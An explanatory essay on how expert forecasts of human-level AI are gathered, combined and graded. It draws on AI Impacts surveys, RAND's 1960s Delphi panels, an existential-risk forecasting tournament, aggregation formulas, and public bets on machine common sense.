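In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had taken theirs in North America. Only 352 people took part, so each figure comes from a fairly small group. But Grace and colleagues found a significant difference in the same direction in 2022 and 2023.

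These researchers had published at the same conferences, read the same definition, and presumably knew much the same technical facts, so differences in expertise can't easily explain the 44-year gap. They may have learned different attitudes to technology, specialised in different parts of AI, or understood an English phrase such as "every task" differently. The survey can't separate these explanations because it recorded where people took their first degree, not where they grew up or now work.

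The combined forecast that year was 45 years, well away from both groups' answers. If AI Impacts had reached more researchers educated in Asia, the published date would have been earlier. A change in the mix of countries between two rounds could therefore look like a change of opinion. The organisers can check for this by comparing each group's answers across rounds.

### Estimates with a name attached

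Much of what the public hears about AI's future comes from individuals speaking under their own names. Readers can examine such a person's reasons, ask what they meant, and remind them of it later. They can't do any of this with an anonymous survey answer. But these individuals are in the news because they are important or have something striking to say, not because anyone sampled them from the field. They also know that colleagues, investors and governments are listening.

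The writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 leading figures in AI for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) and asked them for the year by which human-level AI would have at least an even chance of existing. Eighteen answered, and their average was 2099. Only two, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2029) and the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2200), let Ford publish their names with their dates. The other sixteen may have worried that people would keep associating them with a date. If so, the people willing to be quoted tend to be those with the most unusual opinions.

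People who work for AI companies have more complicated incentives. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, added that they were "very close" to AI that can exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. His claim goes much further than the statement, and the other 1,170 people didn't sign it. The number of signatures can't be converted into a probability, since somebody might sign because they think a 5% chance of runaway progress justifies preparing for it.

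Companies that want investment benefit if people believe their technology is about to transform the world. *RSI Is the New AGI* discusses Anthropic's claims about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It quotes the management professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in the claims but also a lot of sincere belief. The analyst Michael Spencer noted that several very large early investments had just gone to start-ups working on the same idea.

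Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, describes pressure to understate the risk. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon writes that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words for the press to sound sensible. A company leader's public estimate might therefore be higher or lower than their private one, so outsiders can't correct for marketing just by lowering the public figure. Coxon's report is one person's account of private conversations, which Coxon published while leaving in protest.

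Even independent commentators can seem to disagree more, or less, than they do, because they give dates for different events. These are some positions from the second half of 2026:

| Who | Date or probability | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Within a couple of years | AI matches the best human AI researchers |
| Dwarkesh Patel | By 2030 | AI matches the best experts in every field |
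| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | About 20% before 2029 | An intelligence explosion, a rapid spiral of self-improvement, produces AI better than any human expert |
| Ege Erdil | Median of 2040 | Full automation |
| AI Futures Project | 2040 | The date until which it wants the world to delay superintelligence |

Patel set out the first two positions on 13 November in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and also reported a change of mind there. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Erdil gave the other estimates two weeks later in a debate that Patel published.

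Patel's 2030 is a date for AI matching every expert, while Erdil's 2040 is for AI automating all work. Somebody could hold both views if they thought that factories and robots would take another decade to build. Patel's forecast is better compared with Erdil's 20% chance that an explosion will produce something slightly better than the best experts before 2029. The two do appear to disagree here, though part of the difference could come from Patel's later date and Erdil's higher standard.

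The AI Futures Project's 2040 is not a forecast. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group, known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI, wants to slow research so that the world has time to prepare. An organisation that campaigns for delay has a reason to stress how soon superintelligence could otherwise arrive, though people who sincerely expected it soon would also campaign for delay. Its forecasts will also be hard to check if governments take its advice, because an early date will turn out wrong and nobody will be able to tell whether it would have been right without the delay.

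## From many answers to one figure

A survey about common sense might collect a thousand probabilities, but newspapers will report a single figure. To produce one, organisers can let the experts see each other's answers and revise their own until they more or less agree. Gordon and Helmer's panels at RAND revised their answers over several rounds in 1963 and 1964. Organisers can also keep the experts apart and combine their answers arithmetically. AI Impacts' respondents, for example, never see each other's answers.

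### Four rounds of questionnaires

Gordon and Helmer wanted to pool experts' knowledge without holding meetings, where people may give in to a good speaker or a famous colleague, or defend a view because they have already stated it publicly. They used the Delphi method, which keeps the experts apart. Each expert fills in a questionnaire, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's answers, and the experts may then revise their answers.

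RAND approached about 150 people for six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Eighty-two of them returned at least one questionnaire. Just over half were RAND staff or consultants, and the outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. For the science panel, the rounds went like this:

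1. Panellists listed inventions and discoveries that they thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the lists into 49 items.
2. For each item, panellists divided 100% among a series of future periods.
3. Ten items already had a reasonable consensus, which Gordon and Helmer announced, inviting objections. They sent back 17 of the others, some with new wording. Panellists whose estimates fell outside a stated range had to explain why.
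4. For items that were still in dispute, panellists saw the majority's view next to the minority's reasons, and estimated again.

Gordon and Helmer turned each person's percentages into a "50% year", the year by which that person gave the item an even chance of having happened. Suppose a panellist gave an item 10% for 1965–75, 30% for 1975–85, 40% for 1985–95 and 20% for later. The percentages add up to 40% by 1985. The ten points still missing are a quarter of the 40 given to the next decade, so the 50% year is about a quarter of the way through that decade, or about 1987. The panel's result was the median of these years.

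One item, about drugs that control personality, shows how much could change between rounds:

| Round | What the panel had to date | Questionnaires returned | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Popular use of personality control drugs | 11 | 2050 | 1984–2050 |
| 3 | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produce specific psychological reactions | 18 | 2000 | 1980–2033 |
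| 4 | Nearly the same, but excluding alcohol and specifying changes in personality | 23 | 1983 | 1980–2000 |

Gordon and Helmer reworded items like this one because they suspected, and some panellists had told them, that the answers varied more because of ambiguous wording than because of disagreement about facts. The new wording was, if anything, more demanding, since the drugs now had to be non-narcotic and socially accepted, yet the median date moved 50 years earlier. Perhaps some panellists had first imagined a government drugging its citizens and, after the rewording, thought of a pill for shyness instead.

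They only conjectured that sharper wording had narrowed the range, and were even less sure that it had moved the median. They had good reason to be cautious, because the number of questionnaires shows that at least seven of the 18 people in round 3 can't have estimated the item in round 2. Part of the 50-year shift may therefore have come from new panellists.

The results for an item about correcting hereditary defects by chemical means were closer to what the method's supporters would hope for. The median moved only from 1993 to 2000 and then stayed there, while the gap between the quartiles shrank from 51 years to 26 and then to 20.

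### How the automation panel came to agree about intelligent machines

The automation panel first estimated when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this item with one about when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles at 1985 and 2025. For the last round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only being able to respond to the printed questions. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

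Gordon and Helmer present this as a success for clear wording, but the new wording produced agreement largely because it replaced the original question with a different one. A machine could score 150 on an IQ test and still be far from the most significant intelligence on earth. The science panel considered nearly the same statement as the original and agreed that it wouldn't come true for decades, if ever. Anyone who cited 1990 as the experts' date for machines overtaking people would have been citing an answer to the replacement question.

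The panel's other forecasts about thinking machines were a mixture of the modest and the extravagant:

| Development | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 |
| A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 |
| People extending their intelligence through a direct link between brain and computer | 2010 | 1985–2600 |

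Machines that interpret medical symptoms and robots that do household chores came between the first two. Gordon and Helmer had expected panellists to imagine computers only as servants, and were surprised that they imagined them as colleagues. The science panel also dated the link between brain and computer, with a median of 2020 and an upper quartile of "never", so several rounds of feedback had not brought either panel to agreement on that item.

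### Agreement or conformity

On the questions that four of the panels answered more than once, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five eighths of its original size. Some of this narrowing probably came from better wording and from panellists learning each other's reasons. But the procedure also rewarded conformity, because only people outside the stated range had to write an explanation, and a busy panellist could avoid that work by moving a date a few years. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that feedback exerts mild social pressure, though they thought it milder than the pressure in a meeting.

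They acknowledged other weaknesses. Membership changed so much that 42% of the automation panel's members answered only one questionnaire. Many of the questions, "perhaps even a majority", were ambiguous, and some asked for a single date for something that would happen gradually. One respondent warned that people who agreed about all the technology and politics could still give answers at opposite ends of the range because they had read a question differently.

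Some critics objected that medians and quartiles work against people with unusual opinions, who may turn out to be right. Gordon and Helmer replied that the method gives them a chance to persuade the others, but admitted that they had not insisted enough on hearing the reasons. They had also dropped some items early because opinions diverged and the items seemed less important, so the results for the remaining items may overstate how well the method produces agreement.

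Another objection was that publishing a forecast might change the event. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if nobody publishes anything, but a published forecast of x reduces the chance to 70% − 0.2x because people take precautions. Publishing 70% would then make the true chance 56%. A forecaster can still find a figure that stays correct after publication by solving

x = 70% − 0.2x

which gives about 58%. Gordon and Helmer showed with a graph that at least one such figure exists whether a forecast makes its event more likely or less. The difficulty is therefore practical, because a respondent may be tempted to give the figure that will have the best effect instead of the one they believe.

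### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 gave experts much more opportunity to persuade each other. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October, according to Rose Hadshar, who described the results with the Forecasting Research Institute. They worked in four stages and refined their forecasts and written reasons in teams. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations, and used reciprocal scoring for events after 2030.

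The questions were also more precise than most of RAND's. Extinction, for example, meant that AI had killed everyone or reduced the world's population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. The question was whether fewer than 5,000 people would be alive, so ambiguous wording can explain very little of the disagreement. The two sides disagreed even though they had heard each other's arguments. The teams' summaries set out both cases, including the sceptics' point that AI would have little reason to hunt down people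 in remote places and the reply that it might need to succeed only once.

Different expectations about the pace of AI explain part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap systems that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply, arrives by 2070:

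| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes it, whether or not AGI arrives by 2070 | 0.225% | 2% | About 9 |
| Assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The two questions defined extinction slightly differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, most of the gap between the groups remained when everyone assumed the same arrival date for such machines. If the groups had disagreed only about timing, the gap should have nearly closed, so they must also have disagreed about what the machines would do or how people would respond.

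Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, especially when no outcome will embarrass them for a long time. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates of AI risk would be.

That may be right, but people can also fail to converge without being stubborn. Someone who thinks predicted catastrophes almost never happen will need much more than a good argument about AI to reach 10%, while someone who thinks more intelligent beings usually take control from less intelligent ones starts much higher. Four months of arguing about the details of AI would give them little evidence about either assumption.

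Despite their different estimates, both groups gave the largest share to AI when asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential risks. A single probability halfway between their estimates would describe neither group's opinion and would leave out this agreement.

### Mean, median and odds

When discussion doesn't produce agreement, somebody has to choose a formula. The usual choices are the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, and the median. A third is the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 60% becomes 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. For n people, the steps are:

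1. Turn each probability p into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p).
2. Multiply the odds together and take the nth root of the result, g.
3. Turn g back into a probability, g ÷ (1 + g).

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares two pairs of estimates to show why the formula matters:

| Estimates | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
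| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

In the second pair, one person's estimate is a tenth of what it was in the first. The mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds. This sensitivity is useful if the person who says 0.1% has good reason to be so sure, but it is a serious fault if that person is just overconfident, because the formula gives the most extreme estimate a strong influence.

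The same thing happens near 100%. Suppose three researchers estimate the chance that machines will surpass human common sense by 2040:

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 60%, 95% | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| 20%, 60%, 99.9% | 60% | 60% | 88% |

This slight increase in one researcher's confidence would raise a headline figure based on odds by 22 points. If that researcher said 100%, the combined figure would be 100% whatever the other two said, unless one of them said 0%, in which case the formula would have no answer. The median has the opposite weakness, as it can respond too little to a change. It would still be 60% if the first researcher said 1% instead of 20%.

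Medians can also mislead when people compare them. RAND's war panel estimated the chance of a major war within ten years, and then the chance if governments vigorously pursued the measures each panellist favoured. The median probability was 75% lower in the second case. But when Gordon and Helmer calculated each panellist's own reduction, the median was only 25%. Three imaginary panellists show how both figures can be correct:

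| | Before | After | Own reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist A | 2% | 1.5% | 25% |
| Panellist B | 10% | 2.5% | 75% |
| Panellist C | 40% | 30% | 25% |

The median falls from 10% to 2.5% because B's estimates are in the middle, although the other two expect the measures to have much less effect.

All three formulas assume that the right answer lies between the lowest and highest answers given, which isn't always true. Suppose two researchers would both say 50% without special evidence. One has seen a promising robot and the other a promising theory, and each now says 70%. If the two discoveries are independent evidence, somebody who knew about both should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at 84%. Any average of the two answers is 70%, which would be right if both researchers had seen the same robot. Choosing the right formula therefore requires knowing how much of their evidence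 the experts share, which surveys don't measure.

Despite these problems, the mean of several forecasts never has a worse Brier score (lower is better) than the forecasters' average score. If two people say 60% and 90% and the event happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their mean forecast of 75% scores about 0.06. Averaging can cancel errors that go in different directions, but it can't remove an error that most of the group shares.

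### Giving better experts more weight

One of RAND's respondents complained that they would rather have a single expert's opinion than see it diluted by a crowd of guessers. But it is hard to identify the expert. Gordon and Helmer considered asking panellists to rate their own competence on each question, but saw that people might use the scale differently, so that a modest specialist could rate themselves below a confident amateur.

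The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that first tests the experts on questions from their own field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each quantity, such as last year's rainfall at a certain weather station, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and should be 90% sure that the true value lies between the low and the high. Over 20 questions, about 18 of the true values should fall inside the expert's ranges, and an expert whose ranges contain only ten is badly overconfident.

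Experts also score higher for giving narrow ranges, because very wide ones would include nearly every correct answer. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the narrowness score, and experts whose calibration is too poor may get no weight. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the answers to the real question.

The weights can matter a great deal. Suppose three experts give machines a 30%, 60% and 90% chance of surpassing human common sense by 2040. With equal weights, the result is 60%. If the test questions produce weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is

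0.7 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.1 × 90% = 42%

Good test questions have answers that the experts can't look up or remember, and experts who do well on them must also be likely to do well on the real question. Volcanologists estimating the danger from one volcano can answer questions about measurements from others. AI researchers could predict next year's benchmark scores, but those who do this well might still be poor at predicting how machines will handle toddlers and quarrels in 2040.

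Short-range questions may also fail to separate the people who disagree most. Karger and colleagues' most worried participants gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future. If their near-term forecasts resemble everyone else's, a test that ends next year will give both groups similar weights, and the long-range disagreement will remain.

The tournament's reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted each other's answers, are a possible substitute because nobody has to wait for the event. Using them would change the result considerably. The median AI expert gave extinction by 2100 a 3% chance, but the median was 0.24% among the fifth of AI experts with the best scores, a group of five people. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known and talked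 to before. A high score could partly reflect how well someone knows the group, which is a poor reason to trust their forecasts about AI.

### How 2047 became 2073

AI Impacts gives every respondent the same weight. To combine their answers, it first turns each one into a full curve, because some people named years and others named probabilities. It fits a gamma distribution to the three points each person supplied. This is a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of the points but usually misses the third.

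Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data and found that some of the fitted curves were far from the respondents' answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduced the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. More than 15% of the curves fitted extremely badly.

The fitting rule partly caused the problem. It minimised the squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities, so moving from 90% to almost 100% counted no more than moving from 50% to 60%, even though the first is a vastly bigger change in odds. Adamczewski tried a rule that penalises such changes more heavily, and then a more flexible curve that passes through all three points. Neither made much difference to the combined result, probably because most of the original curves were acceptable.

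AI Impacts then combines the curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. An analyst could instead average the years for each probability, but a few respondents gave dates so distant that the result would be useless. Among people who named a year for full automation of labour, the median wait for an even chance was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000.

The geometric mean of odds fails too, because for nearly every year some of the curves are practically at 0% or 100%. Analysts can replace extreme values, for instance by treating everything below 1% as 1%, but the result then depends heavily on the cutoff they choose. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean gives roughly the same result as the geometric mean of odds when values below 10% are raised to 10% and values above 90% are lowered to 90%. That is a drastic correction for a survey that asks respondents for the years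 in which they think the probability will reach 10% and 90%.

Adamczewski chose the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years. If half the researchers give at least a 50% chance by 2073, half of them reach 50% in 2073 or earlier, so both methods give the same point. Convenience is a fairly weak argument, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

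The biggest change was combining the question about every task (HLMI) with the one about every occupation (full automation of labour). Fewer people had answered the second question, so Adamczewski drew repeatedly from their answers until both questions had equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, AI Impacts' method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
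| Every occupation, AI Impacts' method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(AI Impacts published 2116 for an even chance of full automation, and Adamczewski's table has 2110.)

One reason to combine the forecasts for tasks and occupations is that the definitions are so similar that a consistent person should give nearly the same date for both. Another is that separate results let people quote whichever they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the survey and found that seven reported a date for either event. Six gave only the date for tasks and one gave both, so readers mostly see the task date, which is the earlier one.

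Nearly all of the 26 years between 2047 and 2073 come from counting the answers about occupations, not from better statistics. Adamczewski's method hardly changes the 50% date for either question taken alone. Someone who thinks the series about surgeons and truck drivers made people consider the question more carefully could give those answers most of the weight and get a date closer to 2110, or keep 2047 if they think the series confused people. Equal weights are reasonable for people who can't tell, but the survey provides no reason to prefer them.

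The last column shows the effect of using the median. The combined date for an 80% chance is 2103, earlier than both of the dates it combines, 2110 and 2843. The mean stays low for a long time if a minority of researchers think the event will take many centuries or never happen. The median isn't affected by how late their dates are, so it climbs faster. It also starts more slowly, because it isn't affected by how confident the most optimistic researchers are. The median's curve is therefore steeper, which makes the experts as a group look surer of the date than the mean does.

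### When the experts form two camps

Suppose ten researchers all give machines a 50% chance of surpassing human common sense by 2040. In a second group of ten, five say 5% and five say 95%. Averaging the probabilities gives 50% for both groups, and so does taking the geometric mean of the odds. But everyone in the first group is unsure, while everyone in the second is confident and half of them will look badly wrong. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell which group produced it.

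The median can be unstable in a divided group. If six of eleven researchers say 5% and five say 95%, the median is 5%. If one of the six switches to 95%, the median jumps to 95%. The mean moves only from 46% to 54%, though no one's estimate is near either figure.

AI Impacts' data show a similar split over full automation of labour. A large majority of the curves give it a very low probability by 2040 or 2060, while a minority give it a high one. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. Most researchers consider full automation nearly certain by 2500, but a substantial minority don't. Opinions about HLMI also vary widely but don't split as sharply into two camps.

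AI Impacts' graphs included a few dozen individual curves, which give an impression of how much respondents disagreed, and a narrow band around the average. The band shows only how much the average might have changed with a different random sample of respondents, which isn't much because there were so many. Readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion, but a band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph.

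Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of the individual curves instead, and is much more confident about this than about the choice of average. In the combined analysis, the median researcher gives a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half range from 1% to 60%. By 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half range from 25% to 100%.

If there is room for only one sentence, Adamczewski would say that experts think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely to be feasible by 2048 (20%) but will probably be feasible by 2103 (80%). This is better than quoting 2073 alone, which sounds like a prediction that something will happen in that year. But it leaves out the disagreement, so people may suppose that most experts would accept both figures. The version with the middle half is better, though longer.

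Some of the spread is a framing effect, caused by differences in how the questions were worded. A purist might conclude that expert opinion is unstable or undefined, and that nobody should combine answers to different questions. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already combines answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities. Anyone who objects in principle would have to publish four separate results for the same event. Adamczewski wants those results to be available too, but thinks people need a summary and will make their own if the organisers don't provide one.

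A survey that followed this advice might report that the median researcher gives a 20% chance that computers could surpass human common sense by 2032 and an 80% chance by 2055, and that the middle half of the answers for 2040 range from 15% to 90%. It would not reduce these answers to a single "60% chance". It would also report the results for each wording of the question separately, so that readers could use the version they trust most.

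## How earlier estimates turned out

Few people have put a date on machine common sense. Douglas Lenat made an early attempt with his ten-year plan for CYC, which overran by decades. The best-known forecast since then came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind most of today's AI. The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reports his prediction that computers would have common sense within a decade.

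### Common sense by July 2026

The writer Calum Chace repeated Hinton's forecast in a 2016 book, and the economist Robin Hanson offered to bet against it at 50 to 1. Chace writes in *common-sense, Einstein* that Hanson would pay $5,000 if machines had common sense by 23 July 2026, and Chace would pay $100 if they didn't. The decade in Hinton's forecast ended in May 2025, so the bet gave machines about fourteen extra months.

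The computer scientist Daniel Lemire wrote about the bet that year. The title of the post by Lemire, in *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, looks like a new forecast, but the prediction is Hinton's and the date is the deadline of the bet. Lemire sided with Chace "at 50-to-1 odds", and the odds matter a great deal. Betting $100 to win $5,000 is worthwhile for anyone who gives the event a probability above

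100 ÷ (100 + 5,000) ≈ 2%

At these odds, Lemire could back Chace and still think that Hinton was probably wrong. Even according to the post, researchers had no idea how to solve the problem. Lemire's reasons were general, such as that companies had a lot to gain from machines with common sense and that ten years is a long time in technology. The bet is therefore weak evidence that either Chace or Lemire expected computers to have common sense by 2026.

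The people involved also meant different things by common sense. Hanson had offered odds against "full human level common sense AI". Chace's account of the terms leaves out "full human level" and describes common sense as a mental model of the world good enough to predict what will happen if somebody throws a chair from a stage into the audience. Hinton had talked about something approaching human-like reasoning and logic. Lemire suggested testing whether software could learn to play unfamiliar video games competently within minutes, though a five-year-old's level at simple games would be enough.

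| What "common sense" means | Did machines have it by July 2026? | Who wins the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton: something approaching human-like reasoning | Yes | Chace |
| Chace: predicting the results of everyday actions | Yes, at least for situations described in words | Chace |
| Lemire: learning all sorts of new games within minutes | Unclear | Nobody yet |
| Hanson: full human level | No | Hanson |

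Any leading chatbot can describe what happens when a chair lands in an audience. By the middle of 2026, the best model had nearly matched people on SimpleBench. But most models had failed the car wash question earlier that year, and full human level presumably includes managing in an unfamiliar kitchen as well as answering questions about one. Nobody seems to have run Lemire's test with the wide variety of new games it requires.

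Chace and Hanson appointed a judge, David Wood, rather than try to agree on a definition. Wood chaired a group called the London Futurists and doesn't appear to have published a verdict. A fair verdict could favor either side, depending on which meaning Wood applies.

Hanson took a bigger risk here than the odds suggest. Suppose somebody in 2016 gave machines a 1% chance of full human common sense by the deadline and a 40% chance of meeting Chace's description, and thought the judge equally likely to apply either. The chance that Chace wins is then

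0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5%

That is ten times the break-even figure, even though this person agrees with Hanson that full human common sense was very unlikely.

Hinton did worse with a forecast that was easier to check, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists it as a miss. Hinton may know more about AI than about how hospitals work. A forecast about common sense is also much easier to get right, because so many different outcomes would count as correct.

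### Bets that are still open

Gary Marcus, who wrote the 2015 review of common-sense reasoning with Ernest Davis, has made several public bets on AI. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) challenged the entrepreneur Elon Musk to bet on general AI. Their tests included answering questions about the characters and conflicts in a novel, and working as a competent cook in any kitchen. A machine that passed the test about the novel would have a good deal of everyday knowledge about people. The kitchen test also requires practical judgement and the physical skill to cook.

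At the end of 2024, Marcus found somebody willing to bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, thought that AI would manage at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. According to Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a panel of judges will decide. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if Brundage is right, and Brundage gives $20,000 if not. To expect to come out ahead, Brundage needed a probability above

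20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

Other forecasters were far more doubtful. In early January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed Brundage with a 17% chance of winning, based on 54 forecasters. It also showed a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030. So Metaculus forecasters already expected machines to pass the test closest to everyday understanding, and doubted only that they would do eight of the ten things on the newer list by 2027.

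The bet won't settle whether machines have common sense. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) says that ordinary people could do some of the ten tasks, but only exceptional people could do others. Brundage might lose the bet because a machine fails to write a Pulitzer-worthy book, but nearly everybody with common sense would fail at that too. Marcus also points out that machines still make things up, which sensible people can usually avoid. That is a better reason to doubt machines' common sense than failing to write such a book.

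Musk has kept making predictions without accepting the bets. In April 2024, he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* grades this as mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In August 2026, Musk predicted that AI would do any digital task at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

### From 1964 to 2012

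The automation panel in RAND's study gave an even chance that a machine would score above 150 on IQ tests by 1990, but no machine came close by then. The panel gave 2010 as the date when people would extend their intelligence through a direct link to a computer, and that didn't happen on time either.

The 1972 poll that Donald Michie reported doesn't fit the reputation for wild optimism that forecasts like these have given early AI researchers. According to AI Impacts, the 67 British and American computer scientists polled were roughly divided between expecting machines with adult human intelligence in 20 years, in 50 years, and in more than 50. About half thought the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

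Those who chose 20 years were wrong, since no computer matched an adult human in 1992. Those who chose 50 years were probably too early as well. Their date was 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and although a few people might say it matched an adult, it couldn't have done most adults' jobs. The people who chose "more than 50 years" were therefore probably right, but their answer was easier to get right because it had no final date.

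The median answer was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that this is longer than in almost all later surveys, where the median was usually 30 to 40 years. The questionnaire seems to have offered only about five options, so somebody who thought 35 years might have had to choose 50. Even so, these researchers weren't more optimistic than their successors, who had seen more decades of disappointment. Forty years later, Müller and Bostrom's respondents still gave the milestone in their survey a 10% chance by 2022.

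The largest collection of older forecasts consists mostly of public statements by individuals. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) started from a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for machines that think about as well as people, and the researchers reduced each to a single year. They found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from older predictions that had already failed.

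The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. One column listed how each person had reached the prediction, and a possible entry was "expert authority", which covered both experts who gave only their intuition and non-experts who relied on what experts said. That label was on 62 predictions and missing from 33, the same numbers that Armstrong and Sotala gave for experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala both accepted the correction.

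The supposed non-experts therefore included AI researchers who had given reasons. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups because each had made several predictions and explained only some of them. Some similarity between the two groups' forecasts is to be expected when the same people appear in both.

Armstrong then divided the same predictions by the kind of person who made them:

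| Who predicted | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

After Grace's correction, the groups look different, though 95 predictions split among four groups are too few for exact comparisons. The predictions of general intelligence researchers resemble those of futurists more than those of other AI researchers. The correction removes the evidence that experts predict no better than anyone else, but the new table isn't evidence that they predict better, because it shows how far ahead people's predicted dates were, and most of those dates hadn't arrived.

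The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Someone who says "in 20 years" every year, with no knowledge of the timing, will be wrong for a long time and then exactly right 20 years before the event.

### The 2016 milestones ten years on

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 tasks, and many of the dates they gave have now passed. Alexander graded the answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and was astonished by how good they were. Alexander counted six milestones that the experts had dated too early and six they had dated too late. Only one, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range of dates they were 90% sure of.

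Alexander then graded the 2022 answers to the same questions, and they looked much worse. The last column below combines these grades with what has happened in mathematics since.

| Milestone | Even chance, asked in 2016 | Even chance, asked in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
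| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its own moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Match the top students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Almost certainly by 2026 |
| Prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

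The forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate in the 2016 survey. Researchers' estimate of when AI would prove publishable theorems was about 40 years too late, since AI has now solved famous problems that mathematicians had worked on for generations. By 2022 researchers had moved their estimate 29 years earlier, but it was still about 11 years too late.

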